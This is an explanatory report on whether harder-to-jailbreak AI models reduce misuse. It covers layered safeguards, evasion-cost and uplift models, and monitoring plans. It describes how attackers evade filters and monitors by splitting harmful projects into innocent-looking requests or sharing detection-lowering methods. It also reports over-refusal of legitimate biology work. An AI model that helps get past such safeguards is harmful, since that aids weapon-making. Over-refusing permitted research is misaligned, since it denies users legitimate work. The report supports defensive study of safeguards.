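# Do better jailbreak defences reduce the risk from AI models with dangerous knowledge?

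## Dangerous knowledge in AI models and the defences around it

The most capable AI models can give advice and do technical work in biology, chemistry and computer security that would help some people cause serious harm. Suppose a person with no laboratory training wants to make a biological weapon, and one of these models could take them through the steps at which beginners fail. The model runs only on the developer's computers, so the person has to use it through software that tries to block dangerous answers. Some users get around that software, and developers put a good deal of effort into making this harder. How much harm that effort prevents depends on what the would-be attacker does when blocked. They may give up, but they may also turn to another company's model or a textbook, or wait some months until an equally able model is free to download.

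In June 2026, Anthropic released a model that was unusually good at exploiting software flaws and had strong research skills in biology. It released the model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with defences that pass requests about cyberattacks, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is the same model with some of the defences switched off, went to a small group of security organisations and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions also share one model, and organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version.

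### Why refusal leaves the knowledge in place

A language model consists of a vast number of numerical values, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text and solves tasks well. The model's abilities are spread through these values, so there is no single part containing its knowledge of toxins that an engineer could find and delete. A model holds hazardous knowledge if, without safeguards, it could produce facts, plans or working code that would materially help someone cause mass harm. This knowledge includes skills as well as facts. For example, Anthropic tested how well its models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is one step in designing the small viruses that carry gene therapies. Models of the Mythos class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them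 for the task. The company warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Abilities that can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes are called dual-use.

The risk from a model depends on its uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the expected harm, compared with what is possible without the model. A model that repeats a public textbook provides hardly any uplift.

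Developers teach a model to decline harmful requests by training it further on examples of them. This refusal training changes when the model gives an answer, but has much less effect on what the model is able to answer. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of tests that asked for working demonstrations that an attacker could exploit a software flaw. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, completed 2.4% of these tasks under ordinary access and 92% under a programme for vetted defenders. The difference reflects all the defences together, so it cannot isolate the effect of refusal training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, provides more direct evidence. It reports that anyone who has a model's weights can often undo refusal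 training easily, which would be hard to explain if the training had erased the model's ability to answer.

Researchers therefore distinguish the unprotected model from the protected model that customers use (some papers call these "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation"). Developers can also try to keep hazardous material out of the training data. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists such filtering among five safeguards in current practice. Filtering makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, for example, who need much of the same virology as weapon makers. The gene-therapy result also suggests that some dangerous abilities come from general skill and might survive the filtering.

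### The path of a request

A user might ask an AI model for help with a failing experiment on a respiratory virus. OpenAI restricts this kind of help for ordinary users. Several defences, or safeguards, are meant to keep that user from getting a full answer.

Refusal training takes place before a model is put into use, and teaches it to decline dangerous requests or answer only the safe part, though it can fail to do so. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's Gemini models, calls this training the first line of defence but says it is still too weak to prevent all misuse. Leading developers now routinely run separate monitoring systems alongside the model.

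An input filter checks the request. OpenAI uses a classifier, a small AI system that sorts text, which must be fast because it scans every conversation. It identifies only whether the conversation touches one of the dangerous subjects. Flagged conversations go to a slower monitor, a model trained to classify answers according to OpenAI's list of threats, which blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

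Other monitors run while the model is writing. Some read activations, the intermediate values that the model computes to produce each word. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, OpenAI's system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* presents reading activations as a promising alternative to monitoring text, because text monitors add delay and computation. Other monitors read the model's written reasoning before the answer appears. At its launch, Fable 5 passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of just blocking them, and notified the user.

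Account review covers many requests together, because a user can split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross risk thresholds to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. Repeated attempts to get restricted help count against the account. The company may then switch the account to a setting where the model refuses more requests, or cut off the account's access to the model's most advanced abilities in biology or computer security. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests.

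In the worst cases, the developer suspends or bans the account. A ban does little to stop someone who can open a new account in minutes, so its effectiveness depends on identity checks (known as KYC, or "know your customer", rules) that tie an account to a verified person or organisation. The same checks can also widen access. For example, OpenAI gives verified security professionals and life-science organisations help that it withholds from others, though it still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous categories.

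The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concludes that all current techniques have flaws, but that layers of them can protect much better than any one. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are independent, but one in ten still gets through when they all miss the same requests. OpenAI trains its refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together.

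Strict defences also block legitimate work, which is known as over-refusal. Anthropic admitted at the launch of Fable 5 that its filters were broader than it wanted, though they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic maintains that its defences are as strong as before. If that is right, better filters can reduce over-refusal without letting more dangerous requests through.

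### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is any way of getting a model to give help that its defences are meant to withhold. Many jailbreaks work once, on one request. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests defences, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of those requests (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

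A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than a single leaked answer because one answer is rarely enough to make a weapon, while a universal jailbreak would help an attacker at every step. OpenAI's biology defences rest on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so the company worries less about one answer that gets past one layer of defence.

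Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects to eliminate universal jailbreaks. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The natural measure of such defences is therefore the evasion cost, the time or money an attacker must spend to get harmful requests answered despite them. FAR.AI estimated this cost in dollars for four leading models and found differences of more than a hundredfold.

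### Access through a company and access to the weights

Most of these layers work only because the model runs on the developer's computers. Customers send requests and receive answers through an interface called an API, and the developer can inspect or block both. The developer can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

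An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A hospital or laboratory can run such a model without sending data to anyone, and safety researchers can study its internals. But the developer permanently gives up control, because it cannot see the private machines that copies spread to.

| Defence | Where it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Before training | Remains, unless someone trains the knowledge back in |
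| Refusal training | In the weights | Remains at first, but is often easy to reverse |
| Input filters and monitors | On the developer's servers | Lost |
| Account review, bans and identity checks | In the developer's customer system | Lost |
| Withdrawal or repair of the model | On the developer's servers | Lost, since old copies stay in use |

AISI's testers did not need to modify the weights of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to get it to carry out hacking tasks. The model occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

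Open-weight models reach a given level of ability some time after the best closed models do, and this delay is called the capability lag. In mid-2026, AISI estimated it at four to seven months for computer attack. During the lag, a dangerous ability is available only in models with defences, so society has a preparation window in which to get ready for its spread. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses a similar term, "defender's window", for computer security. An attacker who doesn't want to wait may switch from a well-defended model to a poorly defended one, or to a method that doesn't involve AI. This is called displacement.

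### Attackers and the harm they can do

OpenAI's threat models for biology and chemistry include lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders. A lone novice would gain the most from patient expert advice but has the fewest resources for evading defences. An organised group has money and perhaps some trained members, and can use several accounts. A state programme employs its own experts, so advice on known methods adds little, but the programme has the resources to search for jailbreaks at length or try to steal the weights.

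As a model improves, it can help different kinds of attackers. OpenAI's "High" level of biological capability is about helping a novice who is trying to make a known pathogen, and its "Critical" level is about helping an expert who is trying to make a new one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it was blocking so much of biology partly because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers.

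*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, focuses on bioweapons and mass cybercrime, which pose different problems for a defender. One successful release of a contagious pathogen may be a catastrophe, and the outbreak could be the first sign that the defences failed. Mass cybercrime does its harm through many thefts and extortions, each with limited effects. Victims notice them, and a developer who sees the pattern can tighten its defences before the total harm grows very large.

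The contrast has exceptions among OpenAI's worst cases in computer security, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software or the disruption of critical infrastructure, where one success could be enough. These cases have become less remote. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

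A simple identity covers both domains:

**expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success**

With invented numbers, ten attempts a year at a bioweapon, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, give an expected 10,000 deaths a year, although in most years nobody dies. A hundred thousand attempts at fraud a year, of which a tenth succeed and cost victims $50,000 each, give losses of about $500 million every year. Halving the chance of success halves both figures. The developer would soon see whether its defence had worked against fraud, but might not find out for decades whether it had worked against bioweapons.

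Jailbreak defences mainly reduce the chance that an attempt to cause harm succeeds. An attacker who cannot get the model's help will use the next best route, so the defences change little if that route is nearly as good. Defences that are hard to evade may also reduce the number of attempts, because some people never start. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* places such safeguards at the first stage of misuse, where attackers gain the capabilities they need. The damage per success depends mostly on other things, such as vaccines, disease surveillance and backups, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, urges society-wide measures to complement technical safeguards. Strong defences may, however, raise the average damage per success, because the attackers who persist are probably more capable.

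### The disagreement

Some people think that making jailbreaks harder reduces misuse because it stops some attackers. Others doubt that any model will refuse reliably enough, and want developers to put more effort into identifying users, monitoring them over many requests and closing accounts. More sceptical critics argue that one company's defences mostly move or postpone the risk, because attackers switch to a weaker model or wait for an open-weight one.

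People who hold these views disagree on four questions. How much time, skill and money does it take to break the best current defences? How much would the withheld knowledge raise an attacker's chance of success? Can the attacker get the same help from another model, or without AI? And if the defences delay attackers by only a few months, how much harm can people prevent by preparing in that time?

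## The view that harder jailbreaks mean less misuse

Most people who might misuse an AI model have limited skill, money and patience. If getting hazardous knowledge out of it takes weeks of work on jailbreaks, some will give up and others will never start. A defence can therefore reduce misuse even if a skilled attacker can break it, which is the main argument for developers to keep making jailbreaks harder.

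AI safety researchers were already making similar arguments in 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the leading models. They feared that later models would be able to guide someone through making a biological weapon, and wanted those models to refuse reliably, which the models of 2023 did not. They did not expect a quick solution, because other researchers had spent a decade trying to make image classifiers resist inputs altered to fool them, and most of the published defences had failed. But a partial defence could still be valuable, because few people know how to invent a new attack and many can only try prompts they write by hand. An attacker with unlimited resources could train a dangerous model from scratch, but real attackers have limited resources.

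The argument depended on two conditions. Closed models had to be more dangerous than open-weight ones, where jailbreak defences offer little protection. Attackers also had to be able to query the closed models, since outsiders can't jailbreak a model that a company keeps to itself. Both conditions still hold for models such as Claude Fable 5, but the first holds only until open-weight models catch up.

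Defences have improved since 2023, though unevenly. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests that FAR.AI described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. But *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's testers also warn in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker stopped by one model may look for another.

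Even a weak defence may put off casual users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical study of open-weight release, includes a case where experts can remove a model's safeguards but opportunistic users may not bother. Other things being equal, releasing the model with these safeguards is better than releasing it without them if the misuse they deter outweighs the trouble they cause for people doing defensive work. The study takes the share of misuse deterred as an input, so it shows only that such safeguards can be worthwhile.

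### How a developer could measure the effort

To know how much misuse a defence prevents, a developer needs to know how long the defence takes to evade and how long attackers are willing to spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out a way to estimate both. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer wants to show that releasing a protected model increases expected harm by less than a set amount. The attackers are novices in the field with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

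The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the project. A red team, whom the developer pays to attack its system, then tries to get answers despite the defences. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each tester's evasion curve plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the defences. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours, the curve stays near zero until then and rises steeply afterwards. A tester who needs a new trick for every request has a curve that rises slowly throughout.

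The developer wants to avoid overrating its defences, so the testers should be better at jailbreaking than a typical novice. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers start with the easiest requests, search the internet for known jailbreaks and buy others on black markets. They also propose paying testers bonuses for success and excluding anyone with shares in the company, who might prefer the defences to pass. Testers who trigger a ban keep their accounts but receive a time penalty. A separate team estimates this penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

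The developer also has to repair its defences during the test as it would after release. Otherwise, a tester who found one good jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests at once. In the hypothetical system, the developer retrains on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours and, during the test, also whenever a tester has fulfilled as many requests as a novice could use in a day.

### From evasion time to expected harm

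The second part of the method, the uplift model, uses time-cost curves, which give the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends a time t on it. The three curves are p_none(t) for a world without the AI model, p_pre(t) for the unprotected model, and p_post(t) for the protected model. Experts estimate p_none(t) and p_pre(t), using tests of the model's dangerous abilities to help with p_pre(t). The developer works out p_post(t) from the red team's results.

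Attackers also differ in how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues describe this with a random variable T, the time that an attacker is willing to invest, whose probability density is f_T(t). In each of the three situations, the expected harm per year is

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt**

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and the integral runs over all times from zero upwards. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, from those who soon lose interest to those who carry on for years. So this is still attempts times chance of success times damage, but the chance of success now depends on time.

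The uplift from the protected model is the difference between the harm with that model and the harm with no model:

**U = R_post − R_none**

R_post uses the curve p_post and R_none uses p_none. (The published formula for R_none contains p_pre, which must be a misprint, because the harm in a world without the model cannot depend on what the model can do.)

One more equation brings in the defences:

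**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

Here r is the number of hazardous requests the attacker has completed so far, and Q is the number an attacker completes per day with the unprotected model, so r/Q is the number of days r requests would take without defences. E(r) is the total time the attacker has spent evading the defences to complete those r requests. It is a random variable because some people find a working jailbreak sooner than others.

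According to the equation, an attacker who has spent r/Q + E(r) days with the protected model is as likely to succeed as one who has spent r/Q days with the unprotected model, because both have the same answers. The defences delay the help without changing its content. They prevent harm when the delay is longer than the attacker will accept.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An attacker needs answers to 300 requests and can use 10 a day, so the project takes 30 days with an unprotected model and 240 days without AI. An attacker succeeds if and only if they work for the required time. The time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the share still working after t days is e^(−t/60).

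| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 30 | 61% | none |
| Protected model, evasion adds 20 days | 50 | 43% | 29% |
| Protected model, evasion adds 60 days | 90 | 22% | 65% |
| No AI model | 240 | 2% | all |

The unprotected model raises the share of successful attempts from 2% to 61%, an uplift of 59 percentage points. A defence that takes 20 days to evade cuts the uplift by 29%, to about 42 points, and one that takes 60 days cuts it by 65%, to about 20 points. Anyone willing to spend 90 days can break either defence and get every answer, but both still prevent a good deal of harm because many attackers stop before then. If evasion added 210 days, the model would save an attacker no time.

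These percentages depend heavily on how patience is distributed among the attackers. If half have a mean patience of 10 days and the other half 110 days, the overall mean is still 60 days, but 60 days of evasion removes only 53% of the uplift. Nearly all the impatient attackers would have dropped out even with an unprotected model, and the patient ones can often outlast the delay.

The defence would stop few organisations with a mean patience of two years. Of these groups, 96% would last the 30 days needed with an unprotected model, and 88% would last the 90 days needed with a protected one. But 72% would succeed without AI, so even an unprotected model gives them much less uplift. The case for jailbreak defences is therefore strongest for attackers who rely heavily on the model and cannot spend long breaking it.

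Anthropic says in a report that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that lone individuals can create threats that were impossible a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story that WDBO, a Florida radio station, carried in September 2026. That would increase the number of unskilled attackers, whom defences are best at stopping. But the report also points to more capable attackers. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed it before publication, saw in it the work of state-sponsored biological weapons developers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The safety case leaves out such attackers because it assumes that the model can raise this risk only by helping novices.

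### When someone publishes a universal jailbreak

Suppose evasion has been adding 60 days, and then someone publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy. The added time, E(r), falls to zero. Among attackers who start afterwards, the share who succeed rises from 22% to 61%, and expected harm nearly triples.

A new attacker still needs 30 days to work through the requests, so the harm is not immediate. Attackers who have already started finish sooner. Someone 45 days into what was a 90-day project has half the answers and now needs 15 more days instead of 45.

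A quick repair limits the damage. If the developer restores the old defence after 10 days, an attacker who started on the day of publication has 100 answers by then and needs another 60 days to get the other 200. The whole project takes 70 days, and about 31% of attackers last that long.

Clymer and colleagues run a simulation of this kind. Attempts start at random times, and at a chosen moment the defences fail completely. Attackers who have already started keep the chance of success they have reached, then progress as fast as the unprotected model allows. With the example settings, the yearly risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to respond to a dangerous rise in risk within one month, by repairing the defences or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model, so on these settings it has time to spare. Clymer and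 colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and expect that developers would try to act faster.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. That may be too optimistic, since a widely shared jailbreak could encourage people who would not otherwise try. Organised groups can also pass on what they learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking. If a member learns a working method from a colleague, the evasion time may be close to zero long before the method is public.

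Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes much the same case for a real product. The company says that it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, well under a month. In one test, training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and checking it took another hour or two. Anthropic trained the classifier on variations of jailbreaks from the first half of a set of red-team attacks. It cut the success rate of the attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%, but it also blocked more harmless biology questions. Fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. Anthropic forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than 10% to 20% of days, but it made this forecast before it had much experience with these defences in use.

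A developer can fix a jailbreak only if it knows about it. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak long before the many other people looking for one, some of whom it pays to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but they found reporting channels poor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A simulation that assumes the developer responds in a month does not apply to a company that may never read the report.

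Restricting access is the more drastic response, and it can work quickly. Fable 5 was withdrawn within days of its launch. But that took government intervention, and a company deciding alone might hesitate to withdraw its main product.

### Whether serious harm takes weeks and many requests

The extra time spent evading defences matters most when an attacker needs the model's help repeatedly. Like OpenAI, Anthropic assumed this would be the usual case. In 2025 it expected the most important biological and chemical threats to take weeks to months and require dozens of requests. It reasoned that someone who has to spend that long on a weapon would benefit far more from continuing advice than from one short conversation.

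Anthropic was not certain of this. A non-expert might get a good plan from the model quickly and then carry it out over months without further help. Anthropic left such cases out of its main analysis and admitted that its protection against them was weaker. In the uplift model, an attacker who needs only five answers faces E(5) instead of E(300), and E(5) may be only hours.

Temporary jailbreaks also become more useful if the attacker can ask many questions at once. In the invented project, suppose that a universal jailbreak works on one day in five and the defences hold on the others. An attacker who can use only 10 answers a day needs 30 days with a working jailbreak, so the project takes about 150 days. An attacker who can save up questions and ask 50 on each of those days needs only six of them, so the project takes about 30 days, the same as with no defences. This can't happen in the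 uplift model, which is built on the assumption that attackers gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests per day. That assumption is more plausible for laboratory work, where the next question depends on the last result, than for planning.

This view fits cyberattacks less well. An attacker can have a model write and test code around the clock, so the pace of the attack does not depend on how fast a person can use the model's answers. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, or where the harm follows too quickly for the developer to respond, and they leave these cases as an open problem. Cyberattacks can also cause harm in many ways, which makes it difficult to write a set of test requests that represents them all.

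### What else the model and its defences might change

In the uplift model, AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so the number of attempts a and the damage D are the same with and without AI. But an AI model might also help an attacker choose a more damaging weapon, or make the project look feasible to people who would not otherwise have considered it. Both effects would raise the harm from an unprotected model above the estimate. Strong defences might then prevent more harm than the equations suggest, since they could discourage these people from starting. If the defences fail, the same effects would make the harm greater than estimated.

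The equation for the protected model also implies that an attacker who gets past the defences receives help as good as the unprotected model's, but earlier jailbreaks often made the model's answers worse. In 2025 Anthropic tested one jailbreak with 24 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unprotected model, and the third had a protected model with a tool that applied the jailbreak. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, and the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. This was limited evidence, because each group had eight people and the test covered a single jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against applying the result to all jailbreaks. The evidence is weaker still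 for newer models, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a jailbreak that reduced the performance of three later Claude models by less than 5%.

Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not defences are in place. A sensible attacker would jailbreak only where necessary. If textbooks or a weaker model could answer 250 of the 300 requests in the invented example just as quickly, only 50 would need a jailbreak. At the same evasion time per request, those 50 would add 10 days instead of 60. About 51% of attackers would then persist, and the defence would remove 16% of the uplift instead of 65%.

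Jailbreaks also differ in how much of the defence they remove. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks for computer attacks, based on four factors: how far the jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and how easy the jailbreak is to find. The first factor corresponds roughly to the gap between p_pre and p_none, and the last two correspond roughly to evasion time.

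Anthropic illustrates that gap with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been rated severe, but it would now score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. So a defence can lose its benefit without anyone breaking it, once other tools provide the abilities it blocks.

### How far to trust the estimates

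Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing values that overstate the risk. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and advise caution wherever a safety case depends on its details. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the method as one path among several. A developer might instead argue that its AI model is too weak to be dangerous, or that society can withstand the misuse.

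The time-cost curves are particularly hard to estimate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave three reasons why good scores on biology tests are weak evidence of how much a model would help with a real project lasting months. Nobody knows much about the skills of the likely attackers, experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge (the practical ability to make a written procedure work), and testers have to use safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks. The company had already said in 2025 that it could not confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe, and aimed instead to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm.

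Records of real misuse can only partly test this view. In a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described attempts at misuse in seven areas, including biology and cyberattacks. All of them involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models except one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's answers. That was the only case to involve Fable or Mythos, which are more capable and more heavily defended. This would be expected if strong defences deter attackers, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended, and the report could include only activity that Anthropic had noticed.

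A safety case also needs evidence that the defences are running. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 contractors had access during that period. They were a much smaller group than the public, but their evasion time for these filters was zero, however long a red team might have needed on the public product.

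A developer could allow for such failures by assuming shorter evasion times, more patient attackers and slower repairs. But Clymer and colleagues warn that with too many cautious assumptions, a model would keep raising false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They leave finding reliable but less cautious estimates to future work.

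## The view that identifying and monitoring users matters more

An attacker who spends weeks looking for a jailbreak sends the developer many failed attempts, each from an account. A developer that studied those attempts could find and stop the attacker even if some jailbreaks work. An attacker who needs many answers has to avoid detection every time, because the developer only needs to detect one attempt to stop them.

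Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed a plan based on this idea in January 2024. They were not confident that future models would refuse reliably, so they looked for measures that would work even if those models were as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They thought more robust models would still help considerably, but that identity checks and monitoring would be easier to achieve. The plan works only for models behind an API, not for open-weight ones.

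### A separate service for biology

They had in mind a small team of attackers that lacked top experts and would get stuck while trying to make a biological weapon. The team would keep asking the model for advice and would need at least hundreds of answers. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, says he is no biosecurity expert and is unsure of this assumption.

The developer removes biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the training data of its general model, and checks that the model does poorly on questions about the subject. It then trains a second model on the removed material and sells access to it separately. Its customers prove their identity, for example with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the usual price. The higher price covers the cost of monitoring them and discourages needless use.

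Several deliberately different monitors check each request and answer. One might receive only the question, another only the answer, and a third a paraphrase of both. An attacker whose wording gets past one monitor still has to get past the others, without knowing exactly what text they receive. The monitors are meant to detect attempted jailbreaks as well as questions about weapons. Human experts then read the most suspicious requests, perhaps the top 1%, and a few chosen at random. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the developer permanently bans the customer and refers the case to the FBI. The developer also permanently bans customers who attempt a jailbreak.

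That last rule makes trial and error dangerous for attackers. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a tester who triggers a ban loses some time and carries on, but under the Redwood plan the police may get the passport number of a real attacker who triggers one. Attackers could still practise on an imitation of the system built from open-weight models, so Greenblatt and Shlegeris want red teams to try this too. The system passes if a team of biologists and AI specialists cannot get through about 50 varied requests without a very high chance of being caught.

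### How often the monitors have to succeed

Suppose the monitors and auditors catch each harmful request with probability q, and each request is independent of the others. The chance of catching someone who needs n requests is then

**P = 1 − (1 − q)^n**

Greenblatt and Shlegeris suppose that human experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of all requests, and that this catches 5% of a competent attacker's harmful requests. If the attacker needs to make 100 harmful requests, the chance that none is caught is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The developer would therefore catch about 99.4% of such attackers before they finish.

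The table gives the result for other values.

| Harmful requests needed | Caught if q = 5% | Caught if q = 1% | Caught if q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

An attacker who needs only 10 answers has a 60% chance of getting them all, even at the original detection rate. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that between 1 and 30 very good answers might be dangerous, for instance if the model has excellent high-level ideas or points to the right source. They doubt that so few answers would help a bioterrorist much, but say this may be where people who disagree with their plan differ from them. The case for making jailbreaks harder is also weaker if a few answers are enough.

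The experts also have to read a flagged request before the attacker has collected the remaining answers, and a program can send 100 requests in minutes. The plan would therefore pause any account with many requests waiting for review.

A 0.6% chance of escape is also less reassuring when many people try. Among 200 attackers who each need 100 requests, about one escapes detection on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris reply that the developer would notice so many attempts. They suggest that if more than three FBI investigations into suspected weapon-making are open at once, the developer must either shut the service or make its monitoring much more reliable. This rule would work well in the example, because if all 200 attackers started together, the monitors would catch about ten of them on their first request. But the rule responds only to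 attackers who have been caught, so it offers little protection against a group that has learned to avoid the monitors.

The calculation depends on detections being independent. Suppose 30% of attackers share a method that cuts the detection rate to 0.1% per request, while the other 70% still face 5%. The developer catches 99.4% of the attackers without the method but only about 10% of those with it, or 72% overall. Out of 200 attackers, about 55 now finish instead of about one. The average detection rate has fallen only from 5% to 3.5% per request, and if every attacker faced that average, the developer would still catch 97%. A developer that measured only the average would therefore badly overrate its system. The variety among the monitors is meant to prevent this, because a trick that works on one should fail on another, but it may not be enough if they were all trained on similar examples.

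### Why cybercrime gets looser limits

For computer attacks, Greenblatt and Shlegeris do not propose a separate service. A general model that programs well will probably also be able to hack, so the developer cannot simply move that ability to another service. It has to monitor its main product, where the volume is much larger and customers may not accept identity checks.

They also think defences against cybercrime can miss more requests. Unless models became far better than people at hacking, they expected AI to add to the harm mainly by making hackers' labour cheaper, since thousands of people already hack for a living. They estimate that letting through no more than 100,000 criminal requests might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, which implies average damage of about $1,000 per request. A few hundred answers would therefore be tolerable in cybercrime, but might be enough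 for a catastrophe in biology.

Monitors that use little compute would check every request, and those that use more would check a random sample plus any requests the first group flagged. Human auditors might see only the most suspicious 0.01% of requests. The developer would also estimate the total damage from misuse and start requiring identity checks if the estimate passed a threshold.

This reasoning has held up less well than the biology plan. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals who had broken into a software supplier extracted login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. When an agent can carry out most of a break-in, $1,000 per request may be far too low, and an auditor who reads the log two days later is too late to protect the victims. For the worst computer attacks, such as those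 that spread by themselves, a developer would want limits closer to those for biology.

### Harmful help from harmless-looking requests

The main objection to the plan concerns q. A monitor can catch 5% of an attacker's requests only if some of them look suspicious, and an attacker may be able to split a dangerous project into questions that an ordinary student or engineer might ask. Human experts would then see the attacker's requests only as often as they see innocent ones, which is 0.1% of the time in the Redwood example. Over 100 requests, that gives about a 10% chance of catching the attacker. Even that overstates the chance, because an expert who reads one harmless question on its own has no reason to ban the user.

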